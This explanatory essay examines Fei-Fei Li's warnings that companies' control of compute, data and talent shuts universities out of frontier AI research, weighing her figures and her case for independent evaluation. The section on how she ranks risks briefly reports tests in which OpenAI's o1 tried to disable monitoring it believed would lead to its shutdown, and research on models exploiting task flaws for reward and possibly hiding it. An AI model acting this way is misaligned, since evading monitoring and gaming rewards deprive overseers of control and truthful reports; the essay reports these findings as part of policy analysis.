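# Fei-Fei Li's warnings about academia's shrinking role in frontier AI research

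## Fei-Fei Li and her warning, 2018 to 2026

Fei-Fei Li is a Stanford University computer scientist, best known for the image database ImageNet. Since 2018 she has argued that AI is too important for companies alone to own. Around the start of 2021 she added the more specific complaint that a few firms hold so much of the field's computing power, data and talent that universities cannot do independent research on the most advanced systems. She wants governments to pay for a remedy, and one of her proposals grew into a US programme that supplies academics with computing resources.

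### Career and current posts

Li built ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures, as a young professor. Researchers used it to train and compare image-recognition programs, and in 2012 the success of one of these, the neural network AlexNet, helped set off the deep-learning boom. According to *Fei-Fei Li*, her official biography from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), she directed Stanford's AI Lab from 2013 to 2018. During a sabbatical from January 2017 to September 2018, she was a vice president at Google and chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, the company's business-computing arm. She founded Stanford HAI in 2019 with the former Stanford provost John Etchemendy and the computer scientists Christopher Manning and James Landay. The institute studies AI across all seven of the university's schools. In 2024 she co-founded the start-up World Labs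 to build "world models", AI systems that let machines understand and move through three-dimensional space. In September 2026 World Labs (2026) announced that it would join the chipmaker AMD.

Articles up to early 2026 usually call Li co-director of Stanford HAI, but she no longer holds that post, and Landay now runs the institute. When Stanford reorganised its AI work in May 2026, Li kept the title of founding director and became Special Advisor on AI to the university's president, Jonathan Levin (Stanford University, *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute*, 2026). She is also a senior fellow of the institute, co-chair of its advisory council and Sequoia Professor of Computer Science (Stanford HAI, *About*). AMD completed its purchase of World Labs on 16 November 2026 and made her executive vice president and chief scientist, reporting to the chief executive,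 Lisa Su (Gioino, *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, 2026). AMD sells the kind of chip that Li says universities lack, which is a reason to check her figures carefully, though she was making the argument years before she had any connection with the company.

### Some terms

*Compute* is the computing power that people use to train, run or study AI models. Researchers often count it in chips or chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). The chip is usually a *GPU*, or graphics processing unit. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but GPUs also suit neural networks because they can do many simple calculations at once. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models in existence at a given time. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was a frontier model when Li first cited its cost, but it no longer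 is.

Evaluating a model usually costs a small fraction as much as training it. In training, developers run enormous amounts of data through the model and gradually adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. For a frontier model, this takes thousands of GPUs running for weeks or months. In an evaluation, somebody gives the finished model a set of tasks and scores the results, without changing the parameters. Evaluators mainly need access, either to the developer's paid service, which returns only the outputs, or to the parameters themselves, which let a researcher examine how the model works internally.

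Much research falls between the two. A scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does may have to retrain it repeatedly under different conditions, which takes both the parameters and a fair amount of compute. Li often speaks of AI "research" without separating these activities. A laboratory with a dozen GPUs cannot train a frontier model, but it may well be able to test one if the developer allows it.

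Li uses "public sector" to mean government, nonprofit research bodies and universities, including private ones such as Stanford. Most Americans take the phrase to mean government alone. In 2025 she spoke of "the public sector, especially higher education". She seems to classify institutions by whether they work for profit rather than by who owns them. So when she asks for more support for the public sector, she is asking partly on behalf of her own university.

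### The argument

Li has made her case in testimony, essays, interviews and a memoir. Put together, it comes to four claims:

1. A small number of companies hold most of the compute, data and talent that AI research needs.
2. Universities therefore cannot do research at the frontier.
3. The public loses something that companies will not supply, such as open science, curiosity-driven work and the training of new researchers.
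4. Governments should pay to restore it.

The claims support one another, but none follows from the one before. Even if companies owned most of the world's GPUs, academics could still do frontier work if they could rent enough chips or if developers released their models. Universities could also fall behind without much harm to anyone else, provided that companies published their findings and let outsiders test their products. Li's case therefore depends on what companies withhold as well as how much they own. The request for public money raises the separate, practical question of whether any sum a government is likely to spend would make a difference while the companies' own spending keeps rising.

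### From a toast to a theory

In her memoir, *The Worlds I See*, which The Atlantic excerpted in 2023, Li recalls meeting several of OpenAI's founding members at a local get-together shortly after the company's launch in December 2015. One of them raised a glass and said that everyone doing AI research should "seriously question their role in academia going forward". Li was tempted to scoff but wasn't sure she disagreed. She does not name the speaker, and she published the account about eight years later, so it is better evidence of how she came to see the period than of what OpenAI's founders thought.

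At that stage Li worried about researchers leaving academia. Early in 2015 Uber had hired about 40 roboticists away from Carnegie Mellon University. Later, Andrej Karpathy, one of her closest collaborators, turned down a faculty post at Princeton to join OpenAI, then a laboratory "no one had ever heard of".

Li recalls a 2018 meeting at Google Brain, a Google AI research group, that led her to conclude that "AI was becoming a privilege." The meeting was about neural architecture search, which automates the design of neural networks by training many candidates and keeping the best. Google's researchers were testing a hundred configurations at a time and training eight models for each. Each model had its own GPU, so the work used 800 GPUs, compared with two for AlexNet. Li's own laboratory at Stanford had barely more than a dozen. She remembers GPUs costing about $1,000 each and put the minimum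 cost of joining in at nearly $1 million, before staff, cooling or electricity.

The comparison is vivid but lopsided. Neural architecture search was about the most compute-intensive method of its day, since it trains thousands of networks, and Li was comparing a giant company's shared machines with a single professor's equipment. Her account of her students is probably more telling. She still spent Fridays at Stanford, where requests for Google internships had become daily. She writes that every one of those conversations ended with the student pleading that the research they found most interesting was not possible outside a private laboratory.

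### The 2018 testimony

On 26 June 2018 Li testified before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. In the text of her memoir on the site of its publisher, Macmillan, she calls the occasion "a career first". The hearing record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists her as chairperson and co-founder of AI4ALL, a nonprofit that introduces high-school students to AI research. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, also testified. Li was still on her Google sabbatical, though her written statement refers to this only by mentioning work "with Google researchers worldwide".

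Li wrote in *House Science Committee Testimony* that AI is "too important to be owned by private interests alone". This is the sentence people remember, and it comes from a passage on what government should do. She added that publicly funded research could give the technology "a transparent, ethical foundation". She thought universities were especially well placed to study AI's effects on the world because they have computer scientists, social scientists and humanists on one campus. She also asked businesses to better balance the interests of their shareholders and society.

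In her testimony, Li asserted a public interest in AI research and gave academia a part in serving it, but she did not explain why academia might fail to play that part. She did not raise her later concerns that universities were short of compute and data and that companies were hiring away their staff. The funding she called "vital" was for education and diversity outreach in science and technology. Yet by her own later account, she had sat through the 800-GPU meeting that same year. As a serving Google executive, she may have been unwilling to tell Congress that companies like Google had priced universities out. She may also have understood the meeting's full significance only later.

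### Compute, data and talent

Li diagnosed the problem about two and a half years later, in an essay on her hopes for 2021 in *The Batch*, a newsletter from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI. In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, she argued that American science had done well because universities, government and industry all contributed to it. In her view, AI had tipped the balance towards industry because a few companies held the three most important resources: computing power, data and talent.

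She also described how the three interact. Academics without adequate compute and data cannot do the work they want, so more of them leave for companies. On this account, the brain drain results partly from the other two shortages and only partly from salaries. If that is right, funding for machines and datasets should also help universities keep people, and Li wrote that such funding could reverse the "current exodus". Her remedy was a National Research Cloud, a federally funded supply of compute and data for academics.

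The only figure Li gave for the size of the gap was the cost of GPT-3. Citing an outside analysis, she wrote that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft "may have consumed" compute worth $5 million to $10 million to train the model. She added that no US university had ready access to computation on that scale. Stanford HAI gave out $60 million in research grants over its first seven years, by Stanford University's count, so training GPT-3 once would have taken between a twelfth and a sixth of the total. A rich university could in principle afford that, but it would be absurd to spend so much on a single training run that might fail and that other researchers would want to repeat and vary. The phrase "ready access" matters because academic science runs on many modest grants, which are poorly suited to funding one very large, risky project.

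In the essay, Li also appealed to national competition, a motive that was hardly visible in 2018. She warned that if the United States slipped as a centre of AI innovation, the technology would be less likely to embody democratic values. This argument was presumably more persuasive in Washington than the troubles of professors, and it has remained part of her case ever since.

### The funder becomes part of the problem

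Stanford HAI quantified the gap in a 2024 brief, and that December Li made the case to the United Nations Security Council for public-sector leadership. By the following spring, universities also faced pressure from the Trump administration, which had targeted billions of dollars in grants and revoked thousands of student visas. *Fei-Fei Li, 'godmother of AI,' points to risks of cuts* (Jones, 2025) reported Li's response at an event in San Francisco that May. She said that almost all the "classic knowledge of AI" came from academic research and that she hoped her students could get work visas and a path to immigration.

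These remarks raised a different talent problem. *The Batch* describes researchers who leave universities for companies but mostly stay in the country, whereas a student who loses a visa is lost to universities and companies alike. The remarks also exposed a difficulty with the whole argument, which relies on help from the federal government even though the government was cutting budgets.

A year later Li described the aim a little differently. In 2021 she had wanted academics to "stay on the cutting edge". In Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI's next era* (2026), an interview about the May reorganisation, she said that the goal "isn't simply to keep pace with industry". She thought universities should concentrate on what they alone contribute, which for her means fundamental research, open science and training people to serve the public good. She still wanted "the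 infrastructure that serious AI research now demands", so only her emphasis had changed. The new emphasis makes her position easier to defend, because universities will lose if they try to match the companies model for model, and they need only enough compute to do the work that the companies neglect. She did not say how much compute that would take.

Li made her fullest recent statement in *Fei-Fei Li*, a June 2026 interview in Scientific American. She said compute, data and talent were "rapidly being concentrated in private sectors", while federal investment in science had not risen for many years. She still considered American science the healthiest in the world, and she conceded that the concentration kept innovation moving, "which is a great thing", and that a lot of good technology was coming out of company laboratories. But she objected that the arrangement is "not sustainable in the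 long term", because basic science trains the people and produces the knowledge that later products depend on.

Li's claim is hard to test because the harm it predicts is delayed. If she is right, companies could keep producing impressive results for years while the supply of ideas and trained people behind them ran down, so industry's strong results today are not evidence for or against her. She gave Scientific American no date or measure by which anyone could tell that the decline had begun. She also mentioned that attendance at the main AI conferences has grown about tenfold in five years, with researchers getting younger and coming from more countries, so the field as a whole is not short of recruits. Her worry has to be about where they end up working and what they are free to study there. In November 2026, at the CoRL robotics conference, she tied that worry to whether people can trust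 AI.

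## How far universities have fallen behind in compute, data and talent

In December 2024, Li and six colleagues put numbers to her case in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024). The brief stated that no university in the world could build a frontier AI system "on par with industry", and that companies had over 1,000 times as much compute as universities and models 50 times as large. The main claim has held up, but some of the supporting figures were questionable from the start, and the trend in talent has since reversed.

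### Who builds the leading models

Klyman and colleagues compared output by counting notable models, which the research group Epoch AI lists because they advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or mattered historically. Companies produced 51 in 2023 and universities 15. The gap was much wider in 2025, when companies produced 87 of 95 notable models (91.6%), companies and universities jointly produced five, and universities alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

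The drop from 15 to one probably exaggerates the change. Epoch's staff pick the models by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. The count also varies from year to year. Universities had only three models in 2022, according to a March 2024 Washington Post report republished by ITPro Today as *Silicon Valley pricing academics out AI research*. The academic count also excludes models that universities develop with companies, which is presumably why Tsinghua University and the University of Illinois still rank among the top 20 organisations for 2025.

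*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), which the brief cites, provides stronger evidence. The study covers 650 notable models and defines large models as the top quarter by training compute among models of the same period. University laboratories made about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Because each model is compared with its contemporaries, the growth in model size does not fully explain the fall. By 2022, teams consisting only of company researchers produced 81% of large models. The largest language-style model from an academic-led team, ProtT5-XXL, ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but still used less than 1% of the compute used for industry's largest.

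Money is the obvious reason. According to the brief, Google used almost $200 million worth of compute to develop Gemini Ultra in 2023, 20 to 40 times the estimate Li had quoted for GPT-3. Klyman and colleagues contrast this with the less than $1,000 Google spent in 2017 on its first transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That comparison is more startling but weaker, because the first transformer was a research prototype and Google was spending far more on other experiments at around that time, as Li knew from the 800-GPU meeting. Klyman and colleagues also compare $340 billion of AI investment by industry in 2021 with $1.5 billion in US government funding for academic AI research, but the industry figure covers companies worldwide.

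Besiroglu and colleagues add that universities lack the engineers who keep large clusters running. They also think academics are partly following their own interests, since much academic research does not need a lot of compute.

### Compute

The brief's best-known comparison is between two planned purchases of H100s, the Nvidia chip that was then the best available. In the same week of 2024, Princeton announced it would buy 300 and Meta announced it would buy 350,000, about 1,170 times as many.

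| Owner | H100s owned or planned in 2024 | For each one at Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,800,000 | 6,000 |
| Meta | 350,000 | 1,170 |
| xAI (one training cluster) | 100,000 | 333 |
| Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | over 10,000 | 33 |
| University of Texas at Austin | 600 | 2 |
| Harvard | 384 | 1.3 |
| Princeton | 300 | 1 |

The Washington Post reported that Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 GPUs for all its work, about one for every 5,100 that Meta wanted.

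Both Meta ratios compare chips bought for an entire company with a single research cluster at Princeton. Companies use their chips to run finished models for customers as well as to train new ones. The xAI figure is fairer because it covers a single cluster, which the company was using to train its latest model, Grok. It gives a ratio of 333 to 1 against Princeton, or 167 to 1 against Texas. The gap is then less than a third of the headline figure, but a university would still have no chance of building a rival to Grok.

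The hardware gap between typical published papers from industry and academia is smaller again, and much smaller than Meta's order would suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware behind 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Teams with company authors used hardware about five times as powerful as that of teams without them, and around 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. The fivefold figure predates ChatGPT and is surely too low for the frontier, since companies do not submit their biggest training runs to conferences in that kind of detail.

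All these figures are now out of date. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI chips had the combined power of 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 6.9 million a year earlier. The estimate is broken down by chip designer, not owner, so it can't be used to update the Princeton ratio. But a university had to expand its cluster to about two and a half times its size that year to keep its share.

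Switzerland is the exception in the table. Li said in October 2023 that she knew of no university in the United States, or possibly the world, with more than 1,000 GPUs, according to Stanford News' *Legislation bolsters public AI research efforts* (2023). She may well have been right about individual universities, but a national centre that serves academics can evidently have many more.

### What an academic can do with a few GPUs

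The brief also puts the typical academic's supply at one to eight GPUs. This range comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The results are only a rough guide, because respondents were recruited by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and about 60% were PhD students. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines three out of five or lower. One reported waiting two or three days for a GPU.

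The rest of the paper fits Li's argument less well. Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long academic machines would take to pre-train well-known models. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training. They timed a few training steps under many software settings and calculated the full training time from those. Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days. They estimated that four A100s, the generation before the H100, could do the same job in 18 days with the best settings, or 41 days with ordinary ones.

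Yet Klyman and colleagues, who cite this study, wrote that without adequate compute academics "cannot complete even basic research projects that involve building small foundation models". Li and Russell Wald, Stanford HAI's executive director, similarly told about 200 congressional staffers that universities did not have the resources for basic generative AI research, according to TheWrap's *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They're Fighting To Change That*. That is too strong, because a laboratory with four good chips can build a small model in under three weeks. But it cannot build 50 variants to find out which change made the difference, and larger models quickly become impractical. Pythia-6.9B would occupy the same four chips for 170 days. Only 17% of those surveyed were pre-training models, and their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

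### Data

Li's evidence is weakest on data, and her main example is actually about storage. In October 2023 she described a pilot project that used privacy-protected cameras to monitor care in a Stanford hospital's intensive care units. A few months earlier, the researchers had told her they needed to delete data because they had run out of storage. Stanford News reported that they managed by deleting video recorded while patients were out of the room.

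Stanford is a rich university in Silicon Valley, yet its researchers were short of disks and processors. They already had the data, which Li called the first continuous video from a real clinical setting that researchers had ever had. They had it because Stanford has hospitals, an advantage over most AI companies. The example is therefore better evidence of a gap in compute than in data.

Companies have a clearer advantage in data that is for sale, because universities are unlikely to outbid them. Epoch AI has projected that developers could exhaust the supply of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, and firms have begun to buy private material. Stanford HAI notes that The New York Times licensed its content to Amazon for AI training in May 2025 and that Meta was reportedly in similar talks with news organisations.

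Careful selection of training data can make up for some of this. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit and so part of the public sector as Li uses the term, trained its Olmo 3 models on much less text than leading rivals used, after removing duplicates and filtering for quality. Stanford HAI describes one of them as comparable on several benchmarks to xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. That description is generous, since Stanford HAI's own chart for the 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1% and Grok 4 scoring 92.7%.

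### Talent

According to the brief, new AI PhDs were equally likely to enter industry or academia in 2011, but by 2020 nearly 70% were going to industry. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index continues the series, which covers the United States and Canada. Industry's share peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024, or 62.75% if the total includes graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or doing something else. The number entering academia rose from 79 to 145 over those two years.

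According to the online summary of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), "all of the growth" went to academia. This is nearly true, as academia accounted for 66 of the 80 added to the yearly total across the three main sectors, while industry accounted for eight and government for six.

Stanford HAI, the institute Li founded, concludes that the numbers are evidence against a "brain drain". This complicates Li's argument but doesn't refute it, because industry still takes two new PhDs for every one who goes into academia. The series also covers only first jobs, so it misses professors who leave later, and Klyman and colleagues cite research showing that the net flow from academia to industry had doubled. Universities may also simply have taken the people companies did not hire, since industry's intake barely changed while the supply of graduates grew. Still, anyone who repeats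 the 70% figure today should add that the trend has reversed.

Pay is the most intuitive explanation for why academics leave. The brief puts the average US computer science professor's pay at $113,000 a year and total compensation for AI research scientists "at companies such as Meta" at $335,000, nearly three times as much. This comparison overstates the typical gap because it sets professors at every kind of college against staff at one of the best-paying employers in the world. But it probably understates the gap for the people Stanford most wants to keep. Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the software company Databricks, told The Washington Post that experienced AI engineers with PhDs could earn as much as $20 million over four years.

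### Does a lack of compute drive people out?

Li theorized in *The Batch* that academics leave partly because they cannot get the compute and data they need. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers on closely related questions for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and their answers mostly contradict her theory. More respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding and as a limit on which projects they could pursue. Respondents also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Academics spent less money on compute than industry researchers but reported using similar amounts of hardware. Most academics did not cite compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry.

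The survey's main weakness is its age. According to the project archive, *Compute Survey 2022*, CSET ran it in June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT launched. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, uses the same survey, so it does not independently confirm the findings.

Academics who have already chosen questions to suit their equipment may not feel short of it, and they are unlikely to report rejecting an experiment they never seriously considered. The heaviest users of compute were the most worried about it, and academics were more likely than industry researchers to say their needs were outgrowing their access.

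Compute seems to have been the main constraint for a minority of researchers, probably including most of those who wanted to work on very large models. Li is right about that minority, but she tends to talk as if it were the whole field. The survey also gives some reason to doubt that buying GPUs alone would keep people in universities.

### The s1 model

Li co-authored a paper that tests how much frontier research a university can still do. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1-preview, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers, but did not publish its methods. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get similar behaviour. They fine-tuned an existing model (trained it a little further) on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning.

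The final training run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours. Khandelwal and colleagues give a price for reserving older A100s from Amazon that works out to just under $2 per GPU-hour. Even at five times that rate, the run would have cost about $65.

The researchers then controlled how long the model reasoned. If it went on too long, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and made it answer. If it was about to stop too soon, they suppressed the marker and added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work and correct a mistake. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. AIME 2024 and MATH500 are sets of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond has PhD-level science questions.

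| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (the starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek r1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The s1 model beat o1-preview in mathematics but lost to it in science. Adding "Wait" raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 56.7%, which is only two more correct answers out of 30. By the time the paper appeared, o1 and r1 were well ahead on all three tests, so s1 was never a frontier model.

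It also depended on companies at nearly every step. The Chinese company Alibaba made the starting model, Qwen. Google's Gemini wrote the worked reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude graded answers and sorted the questions by subject. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that for the later s1.1 models, the researchers replaced Gemini's reasoning with reasoning from another company, DeepSeek.

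Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen acquired the ability to reason during pre-training, on trillions of words and word fragments, and that their own training "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reuses the s1 experiments, states this as a finding. If so, the $65 paid only for a small final step, after Alibaba had paid for the expensive part.

The s1 team still showed that the choice of training examples mattered a great deal. Training on a thousand questions picked at random gave a score of 36.7% on AIME, against 50% for the thousand the team selected. Training on all 59,000 candidates used 394 GPU-hours and brought no substantial gain. The team also published the model, data and code, so other academics could build on a kind of system that OpenAI had kept private. They did part of the work on Marlowe, a GPU cluster that Stanford pays for, so modest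 university spending on compute can evidently produce useful science.

### Which kinds of research universities have lost

Universities can no longer build frontier models. Li is right about this, and none of these studies contains evidence to the contrary.

Academics still do a good deal of the work on improving methods, as s1 shows, but mostly the parts that take little compute to test. They struggle to test whether an idea that works in a small model also works in a huge one, or to identify which ingredient made a company's expensive model succeed. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI that links images with text. Researchers at first credited its success to its training objective, and controlled experiments showed only about three years later that the objective mattered less than they had thought. With more compute, academics might have found this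 out sooner.

The study of existing models has grown. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 65 NeurIPS papers in 2021 that studied or used BERT, the language model Google released in 2018, more than three times as many as in 2019. In the 2024 hardware survey, 57% of respondents said they used GPUs to analyse models. But even with more GPUs, academics could closely examine only the models, and the parts of each, that companies choose to share. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code.

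Poorer universities have lost more than rich ones. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences in *The De-democratization of AI*, which the brief also cites. They found that large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities had both increased their presence at major AI conferences since 2012, and they attributed the growing gap between large firms and lower-ranked universities to compute. Stanford, where Li finds most of her examples, therefore belongs to the group of universities that gained. Khandelwal and colleagues heard from a professor whose American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four GPUs.

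## Why she thinks trustworthy AI needs university research

In November 2026, at the CoRL robotics conference in Austin, Texas, Li gave her fullest account of why trustworthy AI depends on the public sector. The moderator, Peter Stone, who had campaigned alongside her for public compute, asked what would make advanced robotics more accessible to researchers, start-ups and students. Her answer appears in a Chinese transcript, 雷峰网's *李飞飞对话苏姿丰*, so her English wording may have been different. She called the failure to resource the public sector one of the biggest mistakes of the most important moment in history. She made the familiar arguments that innovation starts with curiosity-driven research, and that universities train the next generation but are starved of compute. She also said that the public sector must help people understand how AI behaves, by setting benchmarks, explaining the models'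 strengths and faults to the public, and advising the government about them. A second Chinese account, 智东西's *547亿元收购后首次同台！李飞飞对话苏姿丰，详解统一世界模型Atlas* (2026), summarises the exchange similarly.

Li was speaking as AMD's incoming chief scientist, next to her future boss, Lisa Su, who agreed with her completely. Li had made the same case in English in 2023, in GeekWire's *Embrace this messiness*, an interview about her memoir. Speaking of AI's dangers, she said, "You cannot just completely rely on self-reporting by these companies." She asked who had the resources to "open the hood" and who was testing models for fairness, privacy, hallucination and alignment as well as speed.

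In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, a spring 2024 interview with Sara Frueh, Li compared AI with ibuprofen. Most people do not know how the drug works, she said, but they trust it because public and private bodies have studied and evaluated it. She wanted the public sector to do the same for AI. Stanford HAI was already comparing language models, but she said it lacked the resources to do this as well as it wanted to.

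### How she ranks the risks

Li has said that "catastrophic risks to society" such as misinformation, disruption to work, bias and invasions of privacy are more urgent than the threat of human extinction. She made the comparison in MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says*, published in November 2023, though she said she respected the concern of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI could threaten humanity's existence. She told Science Friday, a radio programme, that the risks she named affect everyday people and that the public discussion was unbalanced. She does not seem to have changed her mind. CEO Interviews, a site that compiles profiles from public appearances, quotes her in June 2026 as "more measured" on AI safety rhetoric and as complaining of "so much hype".

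Li's list of major risks also includes the growing power of the technology industry at the expense of public research. She said a large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which shuts academics out. "Where does that leave science for public good?" she asked. She told GeekWire that policymakers were meeting business leaders "left and right" and also needed to hear from academics. She added that the public wants AI to help cure cancer, while some companies want to use it to sell advertising.

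Concentration affects which problems people work on, whom governments listen to and who can notice when something goes wrong. It is a risk even if every company behaves well, because it makes the other harms on her list harder to find and correct.

People who worry more about extinction would reply that urgency is the wrong test for a harm that nobody can undo. A report that Li co-led takes the possibility of such harm more seriously than her interviews do. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked her and two other scholars to advise the state on governing generative AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns of "potentially irreversible harms" and describes tests in which models tried to evade human control. In one, researchers led OpenAI's o1 to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down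 if it pursued its goal. It tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues thought that none of the cases was likely to show an immediate risk.

Li told GeekWire that existential risks were themselves a reason to have somebody outside the companies examine how their AI works. Her case for outside scrutiny therefore doesn't depend on how she ranks AI's risks, and anyone who fears existential risks more than she does has a stronger reason to agree.

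### The argument, reconstructed

Li has made this argument in pieces, over several years. The following is a reconstruction from her interviews, essays and policy work:

1. People can trust a judgement of an AI system only if it comes from experts who are independent of the seller.
2. Companies pursue profit and are publishing less of their research, so the public cannot rely on them for such judgements.
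3. Universities exist to produce public knowledge, so they are well suited to the job.
4. Universities cannot do the job without much more compute, data and staff.

If all four claims are true, governments that want trustworthy AI have a good reason to pay for university research. The first claim is the strongest. Li gives the most attention to the fourth, but it is true of only some of the work.

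### Independence from the seller

Bommasani and colleagues support the first premise with the history of the energy industry. Energy companies did not fully share their climate research with policymakers, and outside assessment could have given governments better evidence. The report also distinguishes between tests by the developer, by its paid contractors and by third parties. It says third parties have no commercial ties to the developer and can draw on thousands of willing testers with more varied backgrounds than any company's staff.

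The best counterargument is that developers know their own models better than anyone else and publish unflattering results. The 5% figure for o1 comes from OpenAI's own safety report. Bommasani and colleagues also cite OpenAI research on models that exploited flaws in their tasks to earn rewards and might learn to hide it. Self-reporting is useful, but the public sees only what a company decides to publish, so their report's slogan of "trust but verify" seems about right.

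Independence is also harder to secure than Li's remarks suggest. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose whether they pay outside testers and whether they limit what those testers can say. Their example is Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the lists of notable models. Epoch tested OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had paid for, and did not at first disclose the funding.

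Li's ibuprofen comparison supports independent checks on AI, but not especially checks by universities. Drug companies pay for most of the trials behind new medicines. The public can rely on those trials largely because a regulator can demand the data and block the drug's sale. University researchers would not have that power over AI companies such as OpenAI, even if they had large GPU clusters.

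### Companies and open science

Li, John Etchemendy, James Landay and Christopher Manning argued for the second premise in Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (October 2025). They wrote that Google DeepMind no longer published technical details of its leading models and had introduced six-month embargoes on papers. Meta had announced drastic cuts to FAIR, its fundamental research unit, and OpenAI and other laboratories increasingly preferred blog posts and product launches to peer-reviewed papers. The four called this retreat "understandable", given how expensive models are and how fiercely the companies compete.

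These examples are persuasive, but the profit motive can't be the whole explanation. The essay's list of open tools used to build modern AI includes TensorFlow and PyTorch, which came from Google and Facebook, and both companies wanted profits then too. Presumably secrecy became more valuable once the models themselves were the product. Some companies still give a lot away, and Li's s1 project started from a model that Alibaba had released.

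The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public, is better evidence that companies disclose little. Bommasani and colleagues report average scores of 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models once people use them. These scores show that outsiders have little information to work with, although one year's results cannot show that disclosure is falling.

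If a company keeps its data and methods secret, outside testers can still measure how often its model gives dangerous advice, but it is much harder for them to find out why.

### Universities as neutral arbiters

The October 2025 essay argues that universities can put openness first because they are not organised around shareholders or product launches. In their 2024 brief, Klyman and colleagues wrote that academia, with the resources, could be "a more neutral arbiter in policy discussions". They were writing about lobbying in Washington, where large technology companies leave little room for other voices. In her own remarks, Li extends the idea of academia as a neutral arbiter to the testing of models.

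The claim that universities are "more neutral" is rightly modest, because they also have ties to industry. Stanford HAI describes industry partners as part of the network through which it hopes to serve the public good. In November 2026 it awarded $3.5 million to seven research teams through its Hoffman-Yee grants, whose donors include Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early funder of OpenAI. Li was a Google executive while on leave from Stanford and now holds senior positions at both AMD and Stanford. These ties don't show that anyone has distorted a result, but academics who depend on companies for money, chips or their students' future jobs have a reason to choose research questions that are less critical of those companies.

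Companies also influence researchers by controlling access to their models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers who test AI systems that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into the company's access programmes. Some applicants without connections heard nothing back. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem is.

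Li's best reply is that these are reasons to give universities public money. Public funding would make them less dependent on companies, and one compromised laboratory matters less when there are many universities and funders. But government money comes with conditions too, as American universities found when the Trump administration targeted their grants in 2025. A mix of funders is probably safer than any single one.

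A more practical objection is that universities are not really organised for this work. Somebody must repeat the evaluations every time a company releases a new model, but academics generally win promotion for new ideas. Klyman and colleagues partly concede this, saying universities would have to change how they assign credit and decide tenure before large teams could work well.

Other bodies already do some of the testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading companies' models under agreements with them. Gray Swan, a security start-up, runs public contests in which people try to make AI models break their safety rules.

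The British institute is part of the public sector as Li defines it, so its work supports what she said at CoRL. It also shows that a government can get independent tests without universities. Gray Swan doesn't fit her scheme at all, but it sells security services and may want AI developers as customers, so it is less obviously independent. Universities have one advantage over both, because a professor can spend years on a question that no minister or customer has asked.

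### What different studies cost

At CoRL, Li said that when people ask her what AI is, she tells them that AI is computing and computing is AI. This helps explain why she treats a shortage of chips as a threat to evaluation. But evaluation and related research include very different kinds of work, and one project's computing bill can be 400,000 times another's.

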